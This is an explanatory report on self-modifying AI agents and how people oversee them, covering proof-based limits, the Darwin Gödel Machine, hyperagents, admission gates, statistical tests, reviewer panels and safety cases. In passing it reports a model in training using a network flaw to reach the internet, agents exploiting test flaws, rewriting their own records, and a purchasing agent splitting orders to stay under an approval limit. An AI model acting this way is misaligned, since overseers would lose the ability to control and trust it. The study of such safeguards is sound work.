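No checker can predict the behaviour of every program, even with unlimited computing power. Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, states that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it will ever order the drone across the fence. For example, an engineer could write a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and gives the order if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To judge this program, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. The engineer could also replace the number search with any other calculation and have the program give the order when the calculation finishes. The checker could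 then be used to tell whether any calculation ever finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can do for all calculations.

The theorem leaves several useful options open:

- A checker may answer "don't know", and the company can refuse every edit that gets this answer. It will lose some harmless edits, but it won't approve one that crosses the fence.
- The company can restrict what the drone may edit. If the drone can change only its alarm threshold, and the editing tool accepts only values between 0.65 and 0.80, a proof that the threshold stays in that range takes one line.
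- A monitor that brakes the drone near the fence doesn't have to predict the program at all.

Schmidhuber adds that the theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is correct but only partly reassuring, because twenty yes-or-no sensors can produce more than 10⁶⁰ different sequences in ten readings, far too many to test one by one.

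### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that relies on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that relies on them. Let T stand for the drone's axioms and proof rules. The drone flies a route only if T proves that the route is safe. Suppose it is deciding whether to install a faster version of itself with the same policy. It can't check every route the new version will fly in advance, so it would try to reason that the successor flies only routes that T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

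The second half of that reasoning is the obstacle. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if T includes ordinary arithmetic, it can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If P is "route 17 is safe", the drone can establish that it may rely on a future proof about route 17 only if T can already prove that the route is safe. The drone therefore cannot establish general trust in T, which would have saved it from checking routes one by one. If T did prove that all of its own proofs are right, it would also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

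A person can see that the successor is as reliable as the drone, since both use T. But this observation can't yield a proof in T that either is reliable.

The drone can avoid the problem by using stronger rules, which consist of T plus the assumption that T's proofs are right. It can then approve a successor that uses only T. Each successor has weaker rules than its predecessor, so ten handovers require ten layers of assumptions at the start. An engineer outside the system can also decide to trust its proofs, as people do whenever they rely on a proof checker. Some changes don't raise the problem. The drone might prove that a successor stores pictures in less space and is otherwise identical, or that a fixed monitor will stop the successor at the fence whatever route it picks.

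Schmidhuber's optimality result does not remove the obstacle, because it covers only rewrites the machine can prove useful, and there may be few of these among the rewrites that install a new proof searcher.

### Test scores instead of proofs

Language models that write code made a less demanding approach practical. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained elusive until capable language-model agents appeared, and later systems required evidence from tests instead of proof.

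*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early system of this kind. It starts with an "improver", a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Because the improver is itself a program, it can work on its own code. Each new improver comes from applying the previous one to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here, I is the improver, L is the language model, which stays the same, and û measures how much an improver helps with other tasks. Suppose the first improver raises the score of a route planner by 4 points and of a battery scheduler by 6, an average of 5. A rewritten improver raises them by 9 and 5, an average of 7. STOP would select the second improver, although it raised the battery scheduler's score by less.

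This selection rule assumes that a program that is good at improving route planners will probably also be good at improving improvers, which is reasonable but not guaranteed. The model found substantial improvements less often when it got an English description of the scoring rule instead of the rule's source code. Selection by score can also reward a program for exploiting flaws in the test instead of getting better at the task.

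### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine around a coding agent, an AI system that fixes and extends software. It begins with one simple agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeats the same cycle:

1. It picks a "parent" from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring lowers it.
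2. The parent goes through records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can edit its own tools, instructions and way of working, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

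Unlike a Gödel machine, the last step doesn't require a new agent to be better than its parent. If an edit lowers an agent's score from 40 to 35 per cent, the new agent still enters the archive, because one of its descendants might perform well. This is a good way to search, but a place in the archive is little evidence that an agent is ready for use, so anyone who deploys one has to apply a stricter test.

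Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model that made the edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change in either experiment, so the gains came from the code around the models. Zhang and colleagues note that models had probably seen SWE-bench during training. The Polyglot result is more convincing because that benchmark is less well known.

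The full system did better than two variants. In one, the original agent made all the changes and improved agents made none. The other kept no archive and always built on its latest version. These results suggest that improved agents made better edits and that keeping old versions helped.

Running so many tests is expensive, so each new agent first attempted 10 tasks, and only promising agents went on to more tasks. For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. They also kept self-modifications traceable and maintained human oversight.

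*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. An agent that scores 30 per cent but has descendants that reach 50 could be worth more than one that scores 40 and whose descendants do no better. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a reviewer has no natural pause in which to check an edit before the agent first uses it.

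### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that an agent that gets better at writing code also gets better at rewriting itself, because that is another coding task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this doesn't hold for poetry, since an agent could learn to write better poems without getting better at editing its own code.

The earlier system also had a fixed step in its improvement procedure. A language model received the agent's code and the record of a task, along with a prompt written by people, and had to propose one general improvement. The new system combines a "task agent", which does the job, and a "meta agent", which makes the changes, in one program called the hyperagent. The meta agent can therefore rewrite itself as well as the task agent. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

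The system can edit its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and the procedure it uses to produce new versions. People control the tests, the task data, the underlying language model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, which versions serve as parents for new ones.

To choose a parent, the system averages the scores of the three best agents, which gives a midpoint m. An agent with score a and n working offspring then gets the weight

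1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. In an invented archive of three agents, m is 0.40 and the chances are as follows:

| Agent | Score | Offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | 0.147 | 16% |
| B | 0.50 | 0 | 0.731 | 79% |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.047 | 5% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system already has five variations on it, so it will probably try B next. It occasionally tries even the weak agent C.

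Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The coding runs lasted 80 rounds and the others 100. The table shows the median results on the final tests.

| Task | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 8.4% | 26.7% | Darwin Gödel Machine: 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% | Existing AI reviewer: 63.0% |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | Standard reward: 0.348 |

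The rise from 0 to 71 per cent overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right 49 per cent of the time, so about 50 per cent is a fairer starting point. A version of the older system that people had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 59.0 per cent on papers and 0.348 on robots, and neither score differed from the hyperagents' by a statistically significant amount. The new system's result is still useful, because it roughly matched the hand-adapted version without needing someone to adapt it to each task.

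### Did it get better at improving?

The most interesting experiment tested the meta agent separately. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems of the standard set at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze each meta agent so that it couldn't improve any further, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The median gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

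| What came from the earlier runs | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the task agent | 10 |
| Only the meta agent | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The first and third rows start with the same task agent and allow the same number of rounds. This comparison is therefore much better than most of those in the audit by Chen and colleagues, and it is good evidence that the improvement procedure had itself improved.

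The rounds may not have used the same amount of computing, because an evolved agent may call the language model more often. The original grader scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix such problems on the paper task could gain a great deal by repeating that fix. Part of the 62 points may come from this one fix rather than from a general ability to make improvements.

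The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64 per cent and those without it reached 61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. If improvements had compounded without limit, progress should have sped up, although the fixed set of tasks may have held it back. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

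The researchers also let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The system then averaged 0.491 across the paper and robot tasks, compared with 0.428 when parents were chosen at random throughout and 0.532 with a rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant. In this experiment, keeping the rule under human control did not measurably lower scores, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit what such a system can edit.

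### Changes that arrive faster than people can read them

The experiments ran in sandboxes with no general internet access and limited time, memory and computing. The agents had no access to the final test tasks. The researchers published logs of every prompt, edit and failure. They report that they maintained human oversight throughout, but their published algorithm has no step in which a person approves an edit, so people were at most on the loop, in the sense used for the depot's drone.

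Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They add that safeguards like theirs may become strained or infeasible as such systems grow more capable.

Their own experiments illustrate the difficulty. A run of 100 rounds on papers and robots used about 33 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to make changes and 50.6 million to test them, or 83.6 million in total. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to read it all. Nobody would have to read it all, because much of the text is the same research papers, fed in again for each new version. But five runs can produce up to 500 new versions, and spending even 10 minutes reviewing each would take 83 hours.

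The logs also show that one change can quickly follow another. One hyperagent stored a note that its latest version was accepting 94 per cent of papers and that an earlier edit had overcorrected. Less than three minutes later, it recorded a new edit meant to fix the problem. An engineer who spent 10 minutes reviewing the earlier edit would have ended up reading about an outdated version.

Such notes can also make oversight easier. The hyperagents, without being asked, built tools to track their scores and remember what had worked. One learned to detect when it was giving nearly every paper the same answer, and after it corrected this, its accuracy rose from 49 to 63 per cent. A supervisor could read these records before deciding which edits to examine. But the supervisor also needs the logs the researchers kept separately, because the agent can rewrite its own record-keeping.

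### Has self-improvement begun?

Some laboratory leaders say AI is already taking over part of its own development. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving his company xAI's Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, though under human supervision.

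Outside reviews are more cautious. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September survey that has not been peer reviewed, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

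Some of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. ABC News reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun of Cornell University points out that developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, so under the broader definition recursive self-improvement began years ago. Nobody has publicly shown a fully autonomous version. Hyperagents fall in between, because they rewrite their own improvement procedure but can't change the language model they run on.

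The rest of the disagreement is about speed, and both sides lack data. As Sarma and colleagues note, the leading companies do not systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI's ideas contribute to better models. Knowing the share of work that AI does is also not enough to calculate how much faster the whole project goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does a quarter of the work ten times as fast. If the tasks have to follow one another, the project still takes 77.5 days, because people need 75 days for their part and AI needs 2.5.

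Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, expects the process to speed up as AI, which works much faster than people, takes over more of the remaining work. He thinks the companies are now much closer to large leaps and calls the attempt probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Thickstun stresses that earlier attempts to have models train and improve new ones brought only minor gains. The published experiments fit Thickstun's account better, but they used small budgets and frozen models, so they are weak evidence about what happens inside a large laboratory. OpenAI has said that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily worth pursuing and that the decision must depend on whether people can keep control.

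Sarma and colleagues warn that, whoever is right about speed, someone who compromised a research agent inside an AI company could subtly influence how the company's future systems develop. These agents already have access to the most sensitive code, data and models.

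## Testing a self-made change before it is kept

Engineers who can't read every edit an agent makes to its own code can still test each edit and reject the bad ones. An admission gate can do this automatically, as long as the agent can't edit the gate. An agent already in use needs a stricter gate than the one for the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, because a bad edit affects the agent's next task.

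### How the self-healing harness works

Sina Tayebati and colleagues describe such a gate for language-model agents in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. The agent's model weights stay fixed. The agent changes itself by writing rules for its own later work, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The harness, a program that runs around the agent, repeats four steps:

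1. Detect: an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after every turn. The harness looks for a score that has stopped rising or has dropped well below its best. A single low score doesn't count, because half-finished work also scores low.
2. Notice: the harness writes its finding to a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up.
3. Heal: the agent reads the finding, examines what went wrong and writes a new rule.
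4. Validate: the gate tests the rule and then keeps or retires it.

The agent can't edit the evaluation service, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of why the gate kept each rule.

To test a rule, the harness replays up to five earlier sessions with the rule in force. Up to three are failures like the one that prompted the rule, and up to two are "protected" cases, in which the agent did at least one thing well. To pass, the rule must raise its target score by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failures, and no measured score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more.

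The scores below are invented.

| | Rule A: check the file path before deleting anything | Rule B: ask the user before touching any file |
|---|---|---|
| Failed session, task completion (target) | 0.40 → 0.70 (+0.30) | 0.40 → 0.75 (+0.35) |
| Protected session, task completion | 0.90 → 0.88 (−0.02) | 0.90 → 0.78 (−0.12) |
| Protected session, correct use of tools | 0.85 → 0.86 (+0.01) | 0.85 → 0.85 (0) |
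| Verdict | Keep | Reject |

Rule B repairs the original failure better than rule A, but it makes the agent ask questions so often that the agent does worse at a job it used to do well. The harness's rule does not allow any gain on the target to offset such a loss.

When the harness can't replay a session, it leaves the new rule in force for three more sessions and counts how often the old failure recurs. If it has no earlier record, it uses a past failure rate of 100%, so a rule passes even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. This fallback doesn't check whether the rule causes damage elsewhere.

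### Fixes that break something else

Tayebati and colleagues tested the harness in 16 pairs of runs. In each pair, the same model did the same tasks with and without the harness, making four attempts at each task. The tasks came from three benchmark families covering everyday apps, command-line jobs, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The four models were two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, plus Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

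The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness kept 1,244. Replay decided 803 of the verdicts and led to 383 rejections. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked before, so a test that checked only that failure would have kept them. They made up a third of the 631 rules that fixed their target in replay.

The true rate of damage could be higher or lower. Each test used at most two protected cases, and the harness didn't choose the ones the rule was most likely to harm, so it probably missed some damage. But agents' results also vary between attempts, so some of the apparent damage may be due to chance. A full replay compares four scores in each of five sessions, or 20 scores in total. If each score independently had a 2 per cent chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, a harmless rule would fail the replay about a third of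 the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

The harness used the fallback in the other 1,503 cases, which account for 824 of the 1,244 rules it kept. It therefore kept about two thirds of its rules without this check for damage elsewhere. On the command-line tasks, where it couldn't replay anything, it kept all 70 proposals.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs. The gains were mostly small, and only two had 95 per cent confidence intervals that excluded zero. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Such a consistent result would be unlikely by chance, although the pairs share tasks and so aren't independent. The harness also raised total spending to 1.72 times the baseline and slowed the agents down. With one model, an average attempt at an app task took 109 seconds instead of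 17.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the gate. Tayebati and colleagues designed a comparison with an otherwise identical harness that keeps every proposed rule immediately, but they did not run it, so the gains might come simply from letting agents write rules. The 211 rejections show that the agents often proposed rules that failed the test for damage, but they don't show how much harm those rules would have done in use.

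### Seventy rules that each passed

Testing changes one at a time can miss harm that many changes cause together. In one run on the app tasks, the harness's advantage over the baseline was 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks, then fell to 0.009, 0.006 and finally −0.016, so the agent ended up doing worse with the harness than without it. Over the same period, the average number of active rules, each of which had passed its own test, grew from 13 to 70.

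Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention as their number grew, or that some rules contradicted each other. Seventy rules form 2,415 pairs, and the gate never tested them pair by pair. The evidence for the decline is moderate. Its p-value was 0.02, but the researchers tested five runs this way, and the chance of at least one such result in five is about 10 per cent even if no run really declined.

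A second check in the harness replays stored cases under all the active rules, but only cases from sessions in which the harness had already detected a failure. The check looks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, whereas this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

The 70 active rules averaged 348 characters, so a person could read them all in about 15 minutes and might spot two that contradict each other. But they couldn't tell from reading whether the number of rules was distracting the model.

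### When a higher score is only luck

Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises their score on a small set of test questions. ZayxShawn (2026) argues in *PACE* that an agent accumulates many useless changes if it applies this rule hundreds of times to the same questions. Similarly, if scientists test 100 useless drugs, a few will seem to work by chance.

PACE tests a change with a series of bets. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and a question counts only if exactly one version gets it right. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the new version on each question that counts. Wealth grows by half if the new version was right and halves if the old one was. PACE keeps the change if wealth reaches 20.

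Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. If it is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, so average wealth can't rise above 1 and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often someone checks the running total, so the test can stop as soon as the total reaches 20.

ZayxShawn tried this on small language models that solved mathematics problems, while a separate language model proposed edits to their instructions. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run. In a separate check on fresh questions, 72 to 100 per cent of those changes brought no improvement, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE kept less than one change per run on average. A simpler test that compared the two versions on a fixed number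 of shared questions did the same, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from requiring proper evidence. The main advantage of the betting method is that the number of questions doesn't have to be chosen beforehand.

PACE's guarantee covers each change separately. Runs in the harness experiment averaged about 144 proposals. If all 144 were useless, up to 7 could be expected to pass. Two other designs set an allowance for errors across the whole run. *SGM* (2025), which describes a "statistical Gödel machine", counts both failed and successful attempts against the allowance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new edit a smaller share of it.

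Suppose the allowance is 5 per cent and each test uses half of what is left. The tenth test gets about 0.005 per cent, so a change would need 25 straight wins under PACE's bets instead of 8. Other schedules shrink more slowly, but any such scheme makes it harder for later changes to pass. In one of ZayxShawn's settings, a related correction rejected the one real improvement. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* states that its combination of methods has no safety proof for an agent whose proposals may exploit weaknesses in the test.

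Ordinary software tests are faster than trial runs. In *Small but Mighty* (2026), a program generates tests from an agent's existing code, and a gate rejects any revision that fails a test the old code passed. The researchers had a language model write 470 revisions of a coding agent's modules, of which 217 changed the code's behaviour in ways meant to represent failures. The generated tests rejected 59.9 per cent of those 217, compared with 25.3 per cent for the tests that came with the code. The generated tests also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the harmless revisions.

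Each decision took 3.5 seconds, so such a gate could check 144 proposals in under nine minutes. But four in ten of the harmful revisions got through. The tests also treat any change in behaviour they detect as a fault, so they work better for edits meant to make code faster or tidier than for edits meant to change how an agent acts.

The agent itself can also run the tests. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), the edited agent and its previous version do the same tasks with the same random seeds, and the agent receives the difference in their results and its margin of error. One agent first edited the wrong place and then changed a value in the wrong direction. It reversed direction and submitted its edit only after five clear tests and a confirmation. This procedure guards against honest mistakes, but requiring outside approval is safer if the agent might misreport its results or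 tamper with the test.

### Safety can drift while scores rise

The harness and PACE experiments found declines in task performance, but an agent can also become less safe while its scores improve. The depot company's purchasing agent, whose split orders fell below the €100 approval limit, would probably have passed the harness's gate because single items arrived sooner, the agent completed its tasks, and no measured score fell.

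Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that their gate covers only what someone measures, which in their experiments was task reliability. They also assume that the agent is not adversarial, meaning that it does not manipulate the evaluation service, store changes outside the gate's coverage, or write a rule whose harm none of the scores can detect. The purchasing agent could write such a rule without intending to deceive anyone.

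The harness lets developers supply their own scores, so the company could give the gate another one, such as the share of spending that an engineer approved. In the earlier example, this share would fall from 1.00 to 0.38, so the gate would reject the edit.

A slow decline is harder to catch, which is why the plan for the brain-scan program used fixed limits. The harness similarly compares each replay with the score it recorded when it first stored the case. If each edit lowered the approved share by 0.04, the second edit would bring the total loss to 0.08 and fail. This works only for cases stored before the decline began, because newer cases would be compared with a score that had already dropped.

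### Other models as reviewers

In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own program. When the agent submits an edit, fixed checks run first, and then a panel of other language models reviews the code. The edit can't get a clean pass unless enough reviewers take part. The system also takes digital fingerprints of the code before and after the review and cancels the edit if the two differ, so the agent can't change the code during the review.

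One copy of this agent, called Hope, dealt with about 3,600 people over 161 days through web chat, e-mail, voice calls and social media. People could suggest changes, but the agent decided which to pursue. It submitted 1,522 edits to itself for review, and the recent rejection rate was 63.5 per cent. That is nine or ten edits submitted a day, so an engineer who spent 10 minutes on each could have reviewed them all in about an hour and a half a day.

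The high rejection rate suggests that the review was more than a formality, but it doesn't show whether the rejected edits were harmful or the accepted ones safe. Razzhigaev and colleagues concede that the reviewers may share blind spots with the agent. If three reviewers each missed 20 per cent of bad edits independently, less than 1 per cent would get past all three, but if they had identical blind spots, they would all miss the same 20 per cent.

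A cautious company would use both reviewers and replays, because they are good at finding different problems. A replay can expose a fault that nobody would notice by reading the code, while a reviewer can object to an edit that splits orders even if no score measures approvals.

Ouroboros protects its oversight from the agent's own changes less strictly than the harness does. Hope found that its deep self-reviews were failing because they included too much material, so it rewrote the code that selects this material. The repair was apparently useful, but a mistake in that code could keep an important file out of a review. The person who runs the agent can also choose a mode that lets it edit protected files, subject to review.

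The agent doesn't control the stop command. When the operator types "/panic", a supervising program reads the command before the agent does and shuts down all the agent's processes. The agent also can't raise its own spending limit with its ordinary tools. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, so their results are weak evidence of whether the command would stop an agent that did. As with the drone's recall button, stopping the agent doesn't undo its edits.

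### Safety cases before training

Testing a change to a model's weights can't always wait until training is finished, because the model can do harm during training. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

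Eight days after the incident, OpenAI proposed that companies prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants these documents to eventually become safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration because the abilities that emerge in new models make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

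OpenAI's guidelines recommend penalising models that cheat in training, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring them live. They cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Pausing is a better default than level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine goes ahead if the person does nothing.

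OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. People start these training runs, so they are not usually self-modification, but the same kind of review would be useful if an agent could start its own retraining, as the patrol drone might.

A safety case is less direct evidence than a replay because it concerns a model that training hasn't produced yet, whereas the harness tests an existing rule. Much of the safety case must therefore rest on containment and monitoring. The vetoes also belong to managers at the company that wants the run to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit on its abilities. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce this, according to InfoCom's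 Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal also relies partly on a measure whose values outsiders can't verify.

### What people still decide

In the harness experiment, agents proposed about 144 rules per run. At five minutes each, a person would take about 12 hours to review the rules from one run, or about 192 hours for all 16 runs. An automatic gate can save most of that time, but people still have to choose its tests and margins and decide when to stop the agent.

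Someone has to check the judge that scores the agent as well as the agent itself. During development, the harness's judges wrongly marked agents down for using the harness's own tools. Changing the judges' instructions cut this complaint from 14 per cent of the sampled explanations to 0.17 per cent. A gate that relied on the uncorrected scores could have rejected good rules.

The same margin rarely suits every score. A drop of 0.04 in the coherence of an agent's work may not matter, but the same drop in the share of spending that an engineer approved means that 4 more euros in every 100 are spent without approval. The depot's engineer might allow no loss on that score. Because measurements vary by chance, she would then need more test cases to avoid rejecting good changes. Tayebati and colleagues did not test how their results depend on the margins.

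People still need to be able to stop the agent because a rule may already be in use while it is being tested. In the fallback test, the rule affects three real sessions before it is accepted or rejected, and rejecting it can't restore a deleted file. The harness also sent 268 notices labelled "needs_human", about 17 per run, but the paper doesn't explain what a person should do with them. A company that uses such a gate must decide who receives these notices and who may stop the agent.

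That person also needs to be able to stop the system quickly. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. At its average pace, Knight Capital's router would still have made more than 50,000 trades in that time, so an agent on trial also needs limits on what it can do before anyone reacts.

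## Human review of software written at machine speed

The depot's engineer, who can review 36 changes a day while her drones make 120, is invented, but software companies now keep records that allow the same comparison. Although most of these records involve an AI system changing other software rather than itself, they are the best available evidence on how much machine-written code people can check and how soon they notice that something has gone wrong.

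### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used software agents at work at least once a week, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The agents worked on the developers' projects, not on the agents' own code.

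Before an agent started, the developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and drew up a plan with it. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they did catch a mistake midway, some found it more reliable to stop the agent and start again with better instructions than to correct it.

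Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code, and they had to read it again after every correction in case the agent had changed something else. A 600-line change that needs three corrections can therefore mean 2,400 lines of reading. The developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
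- They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

Some developers took shortcuts only on some work, or not at all. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where mistakes do little harm.

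Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and agents in mid-2025 did shorter tasks than today's agents do. Watching an agent matters more when it works for hours, but the old vigilance experiments suggest that people are unlikely to do it well.

### Twice the output, with fewer reviews

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured how review changes when output grows. They studied a business-software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add, or "merge", into the shared code. The developers used AI tools to change the company's products, so this was not self-modification either.

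The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase. In the researchers' preferred model, which removes trends that affected everyone, AI use accounts for a factor of about 1.46.

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies those percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

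| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

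Human review did not keep pace by the throughput test. The 146 approvals without comment are the hardest to judge, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, or may have approved it without reading it closely. Either kind of approval would satisfy a rule like the Pentagon's, which requires a person to approve AI-written changes to critical functions.

Evidence from open-source projects looks contradictory. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and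 Hadfield, 2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading AI projects as output grew, and were far fewer for automated accounts that run fleets of agents.

These findings are compatible, because a long pull request may attract more comments than a short one and still get fewer per line. Reviewers at the company had more code than they could review, but they were not ignoring AI's work in particular. AI-written pull requests there drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones.

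### When Claude Code edits Claude Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading a colleague's changes in 2024 would now need eight hours to read that colleague's daily changes with the same care. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

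Some of this comes close to self-modification. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. Engineers directed the work, and it counts as self-modification only if the system is defined to include the program that connects the model to its tools. The 80 per cent figure covers the whole codebase and doesn't separate changes to Claude's own tools from changes to other software, such as a billing page.

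Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues are losing the will to take ownership of research done by models. This is one person's impression, but it is worrying because it comes from inside a company whose models help build their successors.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

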